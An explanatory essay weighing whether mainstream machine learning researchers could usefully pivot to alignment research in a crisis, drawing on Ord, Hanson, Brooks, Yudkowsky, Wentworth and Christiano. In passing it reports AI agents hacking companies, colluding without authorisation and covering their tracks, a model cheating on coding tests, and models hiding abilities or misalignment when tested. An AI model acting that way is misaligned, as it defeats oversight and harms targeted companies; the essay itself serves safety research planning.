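# Whether mainstream machine learning researchers could pivot to alignment work in a crisis

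## What a crisis pivot would require

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody can check the systems' work. It is part of technical AI safety, which also includes testing models, studying their inner workings and safeguarding against misuse. Most machine learning researchers have never worked on any of this. If alarm about AI rose suddenly, many of them might want to, but people who think about AI risk disagree about how much that would help.

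Far more people work on AI systems in general than on technical safety research. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States were designing, training, scaling or deploying AI systems in March 2026. This figure includes engineers, so it overstates the number of people with research skills, but it also excludes every other country. If 1% of these workers switched to alignment, that would be about 5,200 people, probably more than now do technical safety research full time worldwide.

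AI incidents have already caused sudden alarm. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods) hacked into companies over the summer of 2026, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks. The worst attack, on the software company Hugging Face, was part of why a researcher at the rival developer Anthropic resigned. His warnings reached lawmakers, and some executives at leading AI companies joined calls for a slowdown.

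On one view, someone who trains language models for a living already has most of the skills alignment work demands and could produce something useful within months. On the opposing view, the hard part is choosing what question to ask and what would count as an answer, and people take years to get good at that. Which view looks right depends a good deal on the kind of alignment work.

### How models are built, and what researchers do

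*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make a modern general-purpose model. They collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images or other data. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of connections in the network. Developers don't write the model's abilities as instructions, so they can't simply read what it will do.

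Post-training then refines the model's behaviour. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or reward some outputs and penalise others. For mathematics and code, they can often base the reward on an automatic check of the answer. For other tasks, they commonly rely on people's judgements of which output is better. Alignment becomes difficult here because, if the judges cannot tell a correct answer from a merely convincing one, training rewards both. Finally, developers combine the model with other software, such as content filters and tools that let it act on a computer, and release it.

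Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the daily work of AI development into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, building infrastructure and overseeing training runs. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. On an ordinary day, a researcher might investigate why a training run keeps crashing or why a model scored badly on a standard test.

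AI systems now do much of the work of coding and running well-specified experiments. By Anthropic's own count, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic still sees a human advantage in research taste, the ability to judge in advance which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. This somewhat weakens the simplest case that mainstream researchers could move to alignment, because the coding and experimental skills they could most obviously bring are also the ones AI systems supply most easily.

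### Four kinds of alignment work

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge its results. In some areas, a number that goes up or down is enough to judge them. In what he calls normal science, researchers argue about interpretation, but further experiments can correct them. In conceptual research, they have little to rely on except thinking and arguing. Carlsmith is concerned with handing alignment work to AI systems, but human newcomers also need a way to tell whether the work is good. Sorting alignment work by both how it is judged and what skills it requires suggests four kinds, with loose borders between them.

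Engineering and monitoring work is the closest to ordinary machine learning. It includes building classifiers that flag harmful outputs, logging and reviewing what agents do, confining agents to closed environments, and adjusting training to reduce a known fault. Skills in software engineering, data handling and fine-tuning carry over with little change, and feedback usually comes within hours or days. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites a test on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. A competent newcomer could try to lower that rate and soon know whether it had fallen. It would take longer to find out whether the model had become more honest or had only stopped cheating in the ways the test detects.

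*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, a crisis would partly require people who can apply known methods carefully, which does not take years of thought about alignment. The paper adds that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt good practice, which extra researchers would not supply.

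Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour. Mainstream researchers build and run tests constantly, so their skills in experimental design, statistics and the software for running models at scale all transfer. They can get a score the same day, but it is harder to establish what the score means, because a model may behave differently when it can detect a test. Casper and Mindermann describe behaviour that undermines oversight, including models understating their abilities or concealing misalignment under test, as a major practical problem for safety testing. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it. A human researcher would probably avoid that mistake, but models can pick up much subtler cues that a reviewer would not think to check. Researchers used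 to ordinary benchmarks, where the thing under test does not react to being tested, would have to learn to suspect that a model's behaviour is a response to the test itself.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and how that produces its behaviour. It requires linear algebra, familiarity with network architectures and patience with experiments, all common among machine learning researchers. Feedback is slower than in engineering, but researchers who believe that an internal component causes a behaviour can alter the component and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Carlsmith notes that neuroscience advances slowly partly because its experimenters have such limited access to the brain. Researchers with a model's weights do not have this limit. It is uncertain whether explaining one behaviour in one model helps much in assessing the safety of another.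 Carlsmith is not sure how much even huge amounts of expert-level interpretability research would help in judging whether to trust an AI system, but he thinks it would plausibly help quite a lot.

Conceptual work deals with systems whose output people cannot check, or that do not exist yet. Researchers ask how such a system might go wrong, propose methods that nobody can yet test, and try to say what evidence would justify deploying it. A 2018 proposal, for example, would have two AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can assess claims too difficult to assess directly. Mathematical ability and knowledge of how training shapes behaviour help with this work. The usual method of trying something and looking at the result mostly does not, because the result may come only after people have had to rely on the idea. Experts in the field still disagree about which existing alignment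 research is good, as Carlsmith points out, so a newcomer cannot simply ask them.

Some of this conceptual difficulty arises in work that looks empirical. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute contrast alignment with research on making models more capable, where researchers train a model, measure it, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a deployed model will act against its developers' intentions when that could do serious harm, but nobody can safely set up such a situation to find out. They therefore rely on stand-ins, such as honesty tests or signals from inside the network, and have to judge how well these predict what the model would do.

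They also have to combine the evidence, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a dangerous model has a one in ten chance of passing each of three tests. It would pass all three one time in a thousand if the tests fail independently, but one time in ten if they share a single blind spot. Researchers who wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the chance of the model passing all three by a factor of a hundred, even if each test result were sound.

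One of the main questions is therefore how much of the needed alignment work is conceptual. Carlsmith reports that some people think conceptual alignment research is basically the only kind that matters, while others think it is basically irrelevant. He is cautiously optimistic that empirical work could be enough to reach AI systems that do alignment research as well as top human experts, though he expects conceptual advances to matter at some point on the way to safe superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). People who share his optimism have more reason to expect useful work from mainstream researchers.

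The range of alignment problems that mainstream researchers can work on also changes. Carlsmith observes that as models have improved, researchers have found ways to test ideas about deception and oversight that were once purely theoretical. Others have tried to speed this up by restating safety in terms the mainstream would recognise. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) presented robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety as four problems "ready for research". Restating a problem in this way lets people work on it who could not have framed it themselves, provided the new version preserves what made the problem important.

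### Four conditions for a useful surge

A surge, meaning a rapid inflow of people from other work during a crisis, would succeed only if researchers were willing to leave their current work and did so in time. Organisations would need the supervisors, computing power and access to the models concerned to absorb them. Their new work would also have to address the right problem.

A rough formula shows how these conditions combine:

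U = N × w × a × r × (T − d)

U is the useful work in person-years, and N is the number of researchers with suitable skills. The share who are willing is w, the share whom organisations can absorb is a, and the share who end up on the right problem is r. T is the length of the crisis, and d is the delay before a newcomer is useful, including onboarding time. If T is shorter than d, the newcomers produce no useful work.

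In an invented example, a tenth of 10,000 researchers are willing to pivot, half of those are absorbed, and half of those absorbed work on the right problem, which leaves 250 people. With a delay of six months, a one-year crisis gives 125 person-years of useful work, a three-year crisis gives 625 and a three-month crisis gives none. The formula is crude because it treats researchers as interchangeable and assumes that the work divides freely among them, when some steps have to wait for others. But it does show that even a very large N produces little useful work if any other term is close to zero.

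Whether researchers could pivot in time depends partly on when the alarm comes. A warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to alarm people but not so serious that it is too late to respond. *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against waiting for one. It argues that an AI system capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that leave people a chance to shut it down, so any disaster that serves as a warning will almost certainly come from a much weaker system and will not clearly implicate superintelligence. The events of 2026 partly fit this argument. The agents were far short of superintelligent, yet they caused considerable alarm. Such alarm does not ensure that people draw the right lesson from a weaker system's misbehaviour, and the lesson they draw affects which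 problem the newcomers choose.

Absorbing newcomers would require access to models and internal records as well as desks and salaries. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, examine its internal records. Outsiders could not have done that work without the company's permission. One of three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed said he feared the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. KJZZ reports that OpenAI says it fired the three for mishandling sensitive information and remains committed to outside evaluators. Without access to the relevant models or records, even a thousand willing newcomers would have to work on something else.

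Unlike the other conditions, the one about the right problem could do harm if it isn't met. A researcher whom nobody can place contributes nothing, but one who produces a reassuring but mistaken result may contribute to a decision to deploy a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues stress that alignment lacks the safe cycle of error and correction that other sciences rely on. There is also some reason to expect newcomers to drift towards problems with quick, clear scores, since their training prepared them for those.

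### Weeks, months or years

In a crisis lasting weeks, nearly all the useful work would have to come from the people, mentors and institutions already working on the problem. The tasks would include tracing what a set of agents did, cutting off their access and repairing the controls that failed. Engineers who already know the systems could help at once, but almost anyone else would still be learning them when the crisis ended.

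In a crisis lasting months, companies could reassign whole teams, and outside researchers could learn enough to build monitors, extend evaluations and perhaps run interpretability experiments under supervision. Much would depend on having enough supervisors. A crisis lasting years would leave time for new institutes to form, for students to choose a different subject and for newcomers to develop their own judgement, so even conceptual work might benefit. Nobody would know at the outset how long the crisis would last, though developers could give safety work more time by agreeing to slow down.

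How quickly mainstream researchers could become useful affects what to do with money and careers now. If it would take months, a funder might reasonably hold back resources until the dangerous systems exist and can be studied, and then pay a great many people to study them. If the important skills take years to acquire, few people will be able to use the money saved unless training happens before the crisis. A funder could also take an intermediate course, keeping the field fairly small while paying for more experienced supervisors, shared testing environments and clear statements of open problems, all of which would shorten the delay for researchers who joined later. Building the field early is also risky, since a field that grows around today's models may train its people on questions that turn out not to matter.

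## Whether safety work can wait until the danger is close

Holding back money and people until dangerous AI systems exist makes sense only if late work is worth more than early work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when that is true for work on existential risks, which are those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He found one factor that favours later work and four that favour earlier work.

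### Ord's five factors

The factor that favours delay is nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing distant problems clearly. Suppose someone spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the largest risk, that she picked the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have done her work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by waiting until she understood the problem better.

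Course setting means working out which direction to take. It helps more when done early, because a field that is training people for the wrong problem wastes more the longer it continues. Ord counted his own essay as work of this kind.

He used "self-improvement" to mean anything that makes a person or organisation lastingly more capable and takes little upkeep, such as a degree or better management. Someone who learns to run experiments at 25 has longer to use the skill than someone who learns at 50.

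Growth is work that brings in more labour later. Ord thought an hour spent early in persuading others to join could well yield a hundred hours of labour afterwards. He also warned that a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse, and that growth levels off once the most easily interested people have joined.

Serial depth is the number of research steps that must be done one after another, however many people are available, just as builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. If safety research needs a long chain of discoveries, it has to start early. Ord was least certain about this factor. The examples he knew from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, and he could not say how the benefit of starting early compared with the risk of accidentally working on the wrong problem.

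He guessed, without deriving the figures from data, that specific research done early could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. On this basis he recommended spending the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving more of the research on particular risks to the decades after that.

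Ord still allowed for some early research. It might show whether a risk is credible, help with fundraising, or earn the subject enough academic respect that mainstream researchers later take it up in large numbers. If he was right about academic respect, a later pivot may depend on a small early field.

Ord's analysis also suggests that joining late has an advantage. A researcher who joins once the dangerous systems exist can study them directly, and hasn't spent years guessing what they would be like. Ord thought money and political influence suffer least from nearsightedness, because people can direct them at whatever turns out to matter. Machine learning skill may be similarly flexible, if most of the skill that alignment needs is general.

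### How a shorter horizon changes the advice

Ord thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey of 174 experts, in which the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers.

Twelve of those years have passed, and many forecasts have also moved closer. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves about a one in ten chance that it arrives in less than three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental tasks.

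A shorter horizon weakens the case for growth. A movement growing at a hypothetical 20% a year would be about 240 times larger after thirty years but only two and a half times larger after five. Nearsightedness also matters less, because researchers can now experiment on systems that may well resemble the dangerous ones. Serial depth matters much more, since a two-year chain of research fits easily into thirty years but uses up most of a three-year horizon.

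All of this favours doing more of the research itself now. Ord's 2014 essay allowed for such a change, suggesting that the best career advice might shift over the decades from movement building to gathering flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work. His original "less than a tenth" should not guide anyone who expects transformative AI within ten years, since it assumed that transformative AI was further away.

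He still thinks slow projects can be worth starting. In *Broad Timelines* he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years to produce results keeps roughly 80% of its expected value. One of his examples of slow work is training promising students in AI safety. But he also expects safety to be less neglected later, which makes direct work more valuable now. In some cases, this advantage is larger than the value a slow project loses to the risk of finishing too late.

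Ord firmly rejects waiting until the date is clear. He thinks the uncertainty will probably last until events are under way, when there will be time for only the crudest responses. If so, a surge into alignment work that began only once everyone agreed on the danger would come too late to train many people. But people can become alarmed well before everyone agrees, as they did in 2026, and some researchers would switch to alignment because of that alarm alone.

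### The case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson has probably made the strongest published case for waiting, in AI Impacts' interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) and again in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). He expects AI to deserve a good deal of effort at some point, but argues that it is usually better to wait until a technology exists in a substantial form before dealing with its problems.

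One of his reasons is that controlling a system requires detailed knowledge of it. People have mostly kept past systems under control by knowing how they worked, what jobs they did and where a failure would do harm. If an AI system that schedules taxis stops sending cars to the right places, the firm will soon notice and replace it. Someone who tried to design controls for that system decades in advance would not know what it was connected to or who was buying it.

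Hanson's other main reason for waiting is that money invested today will buy more analysis later, when analysts will also have more to work with. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows to about 4.3 times its size in thirty years but only 1.6 times in ten, so this argument also weakens as the horizon shortens. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that even if AI research is not fully automated until around 2045, people who saved their money may lack good ways to spend it, because the field may be crowded by then.

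He is especially doubtful about building a field in advance, and thinks people should build one only shortly before they need it. He asked AI Impacts to imagine people in the year 1000 setting up a field to study nuclear war or police invasions of privacy. He also worries that years of public warnings will teach people to dismiss the subject, so they take it less seriously once the problem is acute. That would reduce the number of researchers willing to pivot.

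Much of this depends on what Hanson calls lumpiness, meaning how far progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. He grants that early work would make sense if human-level AI might appear all at once. If it were equally likely to arrive in any of the next two hundred years, there would be a half-percent chance of it next year, which he agrees is high enough to act on. He thinks such jumps are unlikely, because innovation in most fields, including computing, has come mainly from many small improvements. He therefore expects people to see problems coming while they can still respond.

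The agents that broke into companies in 2026 fit part of this account, since people were able to stop them. They also left records of a kind nobody could have studied in 2014. But Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and his objection to building a field early relies heavily on that. His test was whether the time needed to build a field roughly matches the time until people need it. If a field takes five to ten years to build and Ord's median of 2038 is about right, the two periods already roughly match, and by Hanson's test that is a reason to build now.

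*Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, disputes the idea that gradual progress makes waiting safe. It agrees that there will be more to do once people know what they are building, but lists problems that researchers can already work on and that will not solve themselves as AI improves. One is to define what it would mean for an AI system to follow norms or limit its own impact, precisely enough that someone could design a system to meet the definition. Delay can also remove options. People may be able to abandon a dangerous line of AI research while it is still decades from success, but they are unlikely to be able to after someone has published working code.

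The writer then imagines AI improving slowly over ten or twenty years while the accidents get worse. After each one, people propose fixes that either fail or make the system less useful, and developers carry on with the more powerful designs. Nobody knows how to solve the problem, even though it is obvious to everyone. In general, if building the dangerous system takes N years and making it safe takes N + 5, a gradual pace does not help.

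This seems right as an objection to Hanson's inference, because people may see a problem and still be unable to fix it in time. It doesn't establish that safety will take longer than the technology, and the extra five years are only an illustration. A large surge of researchers might also shorten those years considerably if many people could share the work, but not if the steps have to happen in order.

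### Brooks's law

Software managers have long faced a smaller version of this problem. Fred Brooks, who had managed a large project at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He admitted he was "oversimplifying outrageously", but the claim became known as Brooks's law.

In his example, three programmers have four months for a job they expect to take twelve person-months. The first quarter of the job takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months remain and they have two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, while the other two carry on. By the end of that month, seven person-months remain, and the team of five has one month to finish.

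They will miss the deadline, but by this calculation the new people help slightly. Five people could do the remaining work in 1.4 months and finish after 4.4 months in all, whereas the original three would have needed five months. Brooks argued that other effects cancel this gain. The manager has to divide the job again among five people, which wastes some finished work, and testing takes longer. The need for communication also grows faster than the team. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three people form three pairs and five people form ten.

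Alignment researchers should need less coordination than programmers who are all writing one program. A group that studies deception in language models need not coordinate with every group that builds monitors. Training is harder to avoid, since only people who already know the work can teach it. But Brooks's law concerns people who arrive near the end of a project. Those who join early have time to make up for the work lost to training them, and we can calculate how much time they need.

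### A surge of 3,000 newcomers

The example that follows is illustrative, and its numbers are assumptions. Suppose that 600 specialists each mentor five newcomers full time for half a year. The field gains 3,000 people and gives up 300 specialist-years of research. The newcomers produce nothing useful while they train, and then work at 30% of a specialist's productivity. If the crisis lasts T years, where T is at least 0.5, the net gain in specialist-years is

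3,000 × 0.3 × (T − 0.5) − 300

If the crisis lasts nine months, the surge leaves the field 75 specialist-years worse off than if the specialists had ignored the newcomers and kept working. It breaks even at ten months. Over two years it adds 1,050 specialist-years, nearly doubling the 1,200 that 600 specialists would have produced alone.

The result depends heavily on the 30%, as the table shows.

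| Newcomer's productivity, relative to a specialist | Break-even | Net gain at nine months | Net gain at one year | Net gain at two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 months | −225 | −150 | +150 |
| 30% | 10 months | −75 | +150 | +1,050 |
| 60% | 8 months | +150 | +600 | +2,400 |

At 5%, breaking even takes two and a half years. Some alignment researchers believe that newcomers' productivity on the hardest problems is close to zero, in which case the time spent mentoring them is never recovered during the crisis. A single average can also mislead, because newcomers might quickly reach 60% when building monitors but stay near zero in conceptual work. A surge could then be well worth having for monitoring but waste mentors' time on conceptual work. Any time specialists spend checking and correcting newcomers' results should be subtracted from the percentage.

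Training time matters even more in a short crisis. If training takes d years, each mentor takes m newcomers, and p is a newcomer's productivity relative to a specialist's, the break-even point is

T = d × (1 + 1/(m × p))

The break-even point is proportional to the training time d, so halving training from six months to three would halve the break-even point from ten months to five. The six-month figure is a guess, and measured onboarding times vary. But the formula strengthens the case for preparing shared test environments before a crisis, even for people who doubt that early research is worth much. It also shows why a mentor might take more newcomers, although training would probably be slower or worse with ten per mentor instead of five.

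The formula does not include the number of mentors, so if only 200 of the 600 specialists took part, mentoring 1,000 newcomers between them, the surge would still break even at ten months. The most it could lose would fall from 300 specialist-years to 100, and the gain over two years from 1,050 to 350. When the length of the crisis is unknown, a field might sensibly begin with some of its specialists and commit more later, although the second group of newcomers would then start late.

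### Steps that have to happen in order

Like the earlier formula for useful work, this arithmetic leaves out serial depth. It counts two specialists working for one year the same as one working for two, even when the second year's work depends on the first year's results. Brooks used the example of pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. He thought much software work was similar, because programmers often have to fix one fault before they can find the next.

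Suppose, again as an invented example, that a safe way of overseeing a new AI system requires six research steps of four months each. Researchers propose a method, test it on a model, discover how it fails, and so on, and each step needs the result of the one before. Specialists working without interruption would finish in two years. If all of them spent the first six months mentoring newcomers who couldn't start the work alone, it would take two and a half years. In a two-year crisis, the surge would gain the field 1,050 specialist-years but delay this work until six months after the deadline.

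Extra people can, however, reduce the delay caused by serial depth. They cannot skip a step, but they can try several approaches to it at once. If each approach has a one in five chance of working, a single attempt will probably fail and someone will have to try again. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. The benefit would be smaller if newcomers with the same training all tried similar approaches. Newcomers or AI agents might also shorten a step by dividing its experiments among themselves.

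No one has a good measurement of how deep alignment research is in this sense. Fixing a known fault in a monitor may take a handful of quick steps. Working out what evidence would justify trusting a system that people cannot check could take many slow steps, and some may have to wait for a new generation of models. Ord's figure of a couple of years came from business projects in which people mostly knew what they were trying to build, so it may be too low for conceptual work.

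Managers could reduce the danger by excusing some specialists from mentoring, starting with those whose results other people are waiting for. Managers can often identify these specialists in engineering, but in conceptual research they may not know which result was delaying the rest of the work until somebody has found it.

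## Whether alignment needs judgement that takes years to learn

Some alignment researchers doubt that people could recognise an important conceptual result even after somebody had found it. Eliezer Yudkowsky expressed this doubt about nearly the whole field in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He had by then worked on the problem for about two decades, mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he helped to found. If he is right, even a 10% estimate of newcomers' productivity would be too high for the problems he thinks matter most.

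### Yudkowsky's argument

Points 38 to 41 of the list contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The field of AI safety has no way to recognise real progress on its most important problems.
2. Accomplished people in other technical fields mostly made their names where they could quickly find out whether a result was right. They may not do equally good work without that feedback.
3. Core alignment research requires an ability to notice deadly difficulties unprompted. Few people have this ability, and Yudkowsky does not know how to train it.
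4. The newcomers cannot tell good alignment work from bad, and neither can the people who fund them.
5. Hiring accomplished people from other fields will therefore not produce great alignment work.

Yudkowsky thought that spending a billion dollars on alignment research would produce mostly useless work, which would obscure any progress elsewhere. He also thought that paying proven geniuses $5 million each would not work.

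He conceded that very talented people have a better chance of contributing to the core of the problem than a random person off the street, especially if they are still in their twenties, genuinely interested and have done their reading. Doing better than a random person is a low bar, but many doctoral students in machine learning could fit this description after some months of study. He also had a little more hope, though not much, for a scheme in which funders would promise large rewards to anyone who turned out to have done good work, and would separately take a chance on funding people who might do some later. The rewards fit awkwardly with the claim that the field cannot recognise good work, since somebody would have to decide who had earned them.

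Yudkowsky thinks outsiders could be useful in principle. In the worlds he imagines surviving, half the people who would have gone into string theory chose alignment instead and made real progress, but those worlds also started earlier. He guesses that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would let people build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. On that view, the world lacks people who can find the right ideas, since it already has enough people who could carry them out.

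This argument is about core research on systems powerful enough to kill everyone. Someone could accept the argument and still expect mainstream researchers to build good monitors for today's AI agents.

### How newcomers drift towards easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) tried to explain how a field could go wrong in this way without anyone intending it. He thinks most of his colleagues are "streetlighting", like someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where they can see.

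He imagines two recent computer science graduates. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. After a few months, she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress and leaves for technical governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems, gets some small results and stays. Funders can see that Bob is getting results but can't tell whether they will ever matter.

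To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between hard and easy problems. After six months, 10% of those working on hard problems have results, compared with 80% of those working on easy ones. If only people with results continue, 5 will be working on hard problems and 40 on easy ones. A surge would subject thousands of people to the same selection.

Academic careers probably make the filter harsher. One commenter on Ruthenis's *Reshaping the AI Industry* (2022), an essay about winning AI researchers over to safety, wrote that doctoral students need a topic that can go from nothing to a paper in less than a year. Supervisors may question the future of students who have no paper at a top conference by their second or third year.

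Wentworth also thinks individuals flinch from hard problems before any funder has rejected them. His example is Carol, who realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check it. She briefly wonders how anyone could manage without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to begin and returns to something easier. She then justifies the switch, perhaps by reasoning that solving a simpler version will help a little.

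This may well happen, but it is hard to test. Solving a simpler version of a problem first is also ordinary scientific practice, and Wentworth offers no way for an outsider to tell whether a researcher is flinching or being sensible. He assumes that most of the field is streetlighting and links to arguments for this elsewhere. He also grants that the selection effect alone doesn't rule out the easy problems being the right ones.

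Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc. He says a doctorate in machine learning no longer shows comparable general technical skill. He has tried training people who lacked the background and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. But the study he means is in mathematics and physics, and some people have already done it. On his account, a suitable physicist might become useful quite quickly, while many machine learning researchers would not.

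The evidence for this is thin. Wentworth reports that physicists who understand the hard problems tend to see ways to approach them, but he is referring to the sort of people who attended ILLIAD, an alignment theory conference. Those people had already chosen the subject and stayed with it, so we can infer little from them about a typical physicist.

### The case for machine learning skill

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) invited the kind of people Yudkowsky and Wentworth doubted. OpenAI called the alignment of superintelligence "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and told people who had succeeded in machine learning but never worked on alignment that this was the time to switch. It promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far and gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems.

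The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a very large scale. Newcomers would have had concrete things to build, including AI systems to help people judge tasks too difficult to judge alone, and automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Researchers would also deliberately train misaligned models and check whether their tests caught them. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can recognise progress, because the experimenters know which models are misaligned, but it works only for kinds of misalignment that somebody has thought to create.

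Newcomers to the team would not have needed to frame the problem, since its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had already done so. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, after both had left, so the team never tested the plan over the full four years. The announcement was also a recruitment notice from a company with an incentive to believe that alignment was tractable. Wentworth argues that leading developers tend to adopt whichever account of AI risk lets them keep building.

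Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI credited as a contributor to the announcement, also appealed in 2023 for the best machine learning researchers to take up alignment. He was nearly as critical of the existing field as Yudkowsky, but drew the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that the effort devoted to alignment so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so its failure to solve alignment is almost no evidence that alignment can't be solved. He wanted researchers to work out which methods might still apply to superhuman systems and then test them on existing models. Working out which methods might apply still requires judgement, so the work he proposed would need people who have it.

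In a comment on Ruthenis's essay, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he thought mainstream researchers greatly underrated methods for improving human supervision, including debate, for more practical reasons. Advocates had marketed the methods badly and lacked benchmarks and datasets, and the experiments required human subjects and a good deal of computing power. Money and organisation could remove most of those obstacles without researchers having to develop rare judgement.

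Yudkowsky's most thorough critic was Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) accepts much of the pessimistic case. He agrees that people tend to choose tractable research and aren't too picky about what it helps with. He also expects that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures won't force them to solve it until too late.

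But Christiano thinks Yudkowsky conflates having to get alignment right the first time it really matters, which may be true, with being unable to learn much from experiments beforehand. He also thinks Yudkowsky infers the difficulty of alignment largely from his own experience working on it. Christiano believes MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most problems that established fields routinely solve, so its failures are weak evidence about what other researchers could do.

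### Whether anyone can recognise good work

Newcomers and funders may be able to recognise good work without being able to produce it. Christiano says that in nearly every area of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He was writing about people checking the work of AI systems, but the point also applies to funders. A reviewer can reject a proposal by finding one case in which it fails, without having a better proposal. It is harder to show that a proposal with no known flaw will work on a system nobody has built.

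Reviewers can also be useful even if they don't recognize valuable work reliably. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 alignment projects are valuable, and that reviewers approve 80% of the valuable ones and 20% of the rest. They approve 40 valuable projects and 190 others, which raises the valuable share from 5% to about 17%. If a second, equally accurate set of reviewers must also approve each project, and their errors are independent of the first set's, 32 valuable projects and 38 others pass, and the share rises to about 46%. The second review doesn't raise the share if both sets of reviewers make the same mistakes.

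So a surge could still help if the field had mediocre judges who made different mistakes. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if the judges do hardly better than chance. He asserts that they are that bad but gives no measurements of it in the list.

The claim about fast feedback is more persuasive, since mainstream researchers do get scores quickly, but they can't make every decision from scores alone. Yudkowsky himself points out that most neural networks used a complicated activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output) for decades before researchers discovered and popularised a much simpler one. Researchers could measure how well each network performed, but they still had to work out what to try next. Some machine learning researchers have therefore practised judging ideas long before the results arrive, though a strong publication record may not show which ones.

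The demand that researchers notice the dangers unprompted seems the weakest part of the argument. A commenter on Christiano's reply couldn't think of another field with such a rule, and noted that nobody expects people working on climate change to have discovered it independently. Christiano adds that a report by his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, describes at least ten technical difficulties of the same type and severity as those on Yudkowsky's list, and that about half of them are not on it. Yudkowsky is therefore not the only person who can find such problems. But specialists wrote the report, so it doesn't show that newcomers could find them.

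### What research taste consists of

Research taste covers several kinds of decision. Researchers have to choose a problem, notice which odd results deserve attention, design experiments that separate rival explanations, and decide when to give up. They may discover within a day that they designed an experiment badly, but may need months to discover that they chose the wrong problem.

Good machine learning researchers have already practised most of the decisions that get quick feedback, but their sense of which problems matter may transfer less well. *a model of research skill*, which draws on interviews with Neel Nanda and other researchers, suggests that research is harder to learn because its feedback is worse than in programming or running a startup.

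Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks people mostly learn research taste. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), he advises newcomers to try things, make predictions and see which ones come true. He says a mentor can speed this up considerably, but that people ultimately learn by doing. He has also warned that taste from other fields often carries over poorly and can bring counterproductive habits.

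Mentors help partly because their feedback comes sooner than a project's results. A researcher who learns three times a year whether a project was a good choice gets fifteen lessons in five years. If she also predicts her mentor's opinion of two ideas every week before hearing it, she gets about a hundred lessons in one year. But these lessons teach her what the mentor thinks, so if the mentor is wrong about which problems matter, she will learn that mistake just as quickly.

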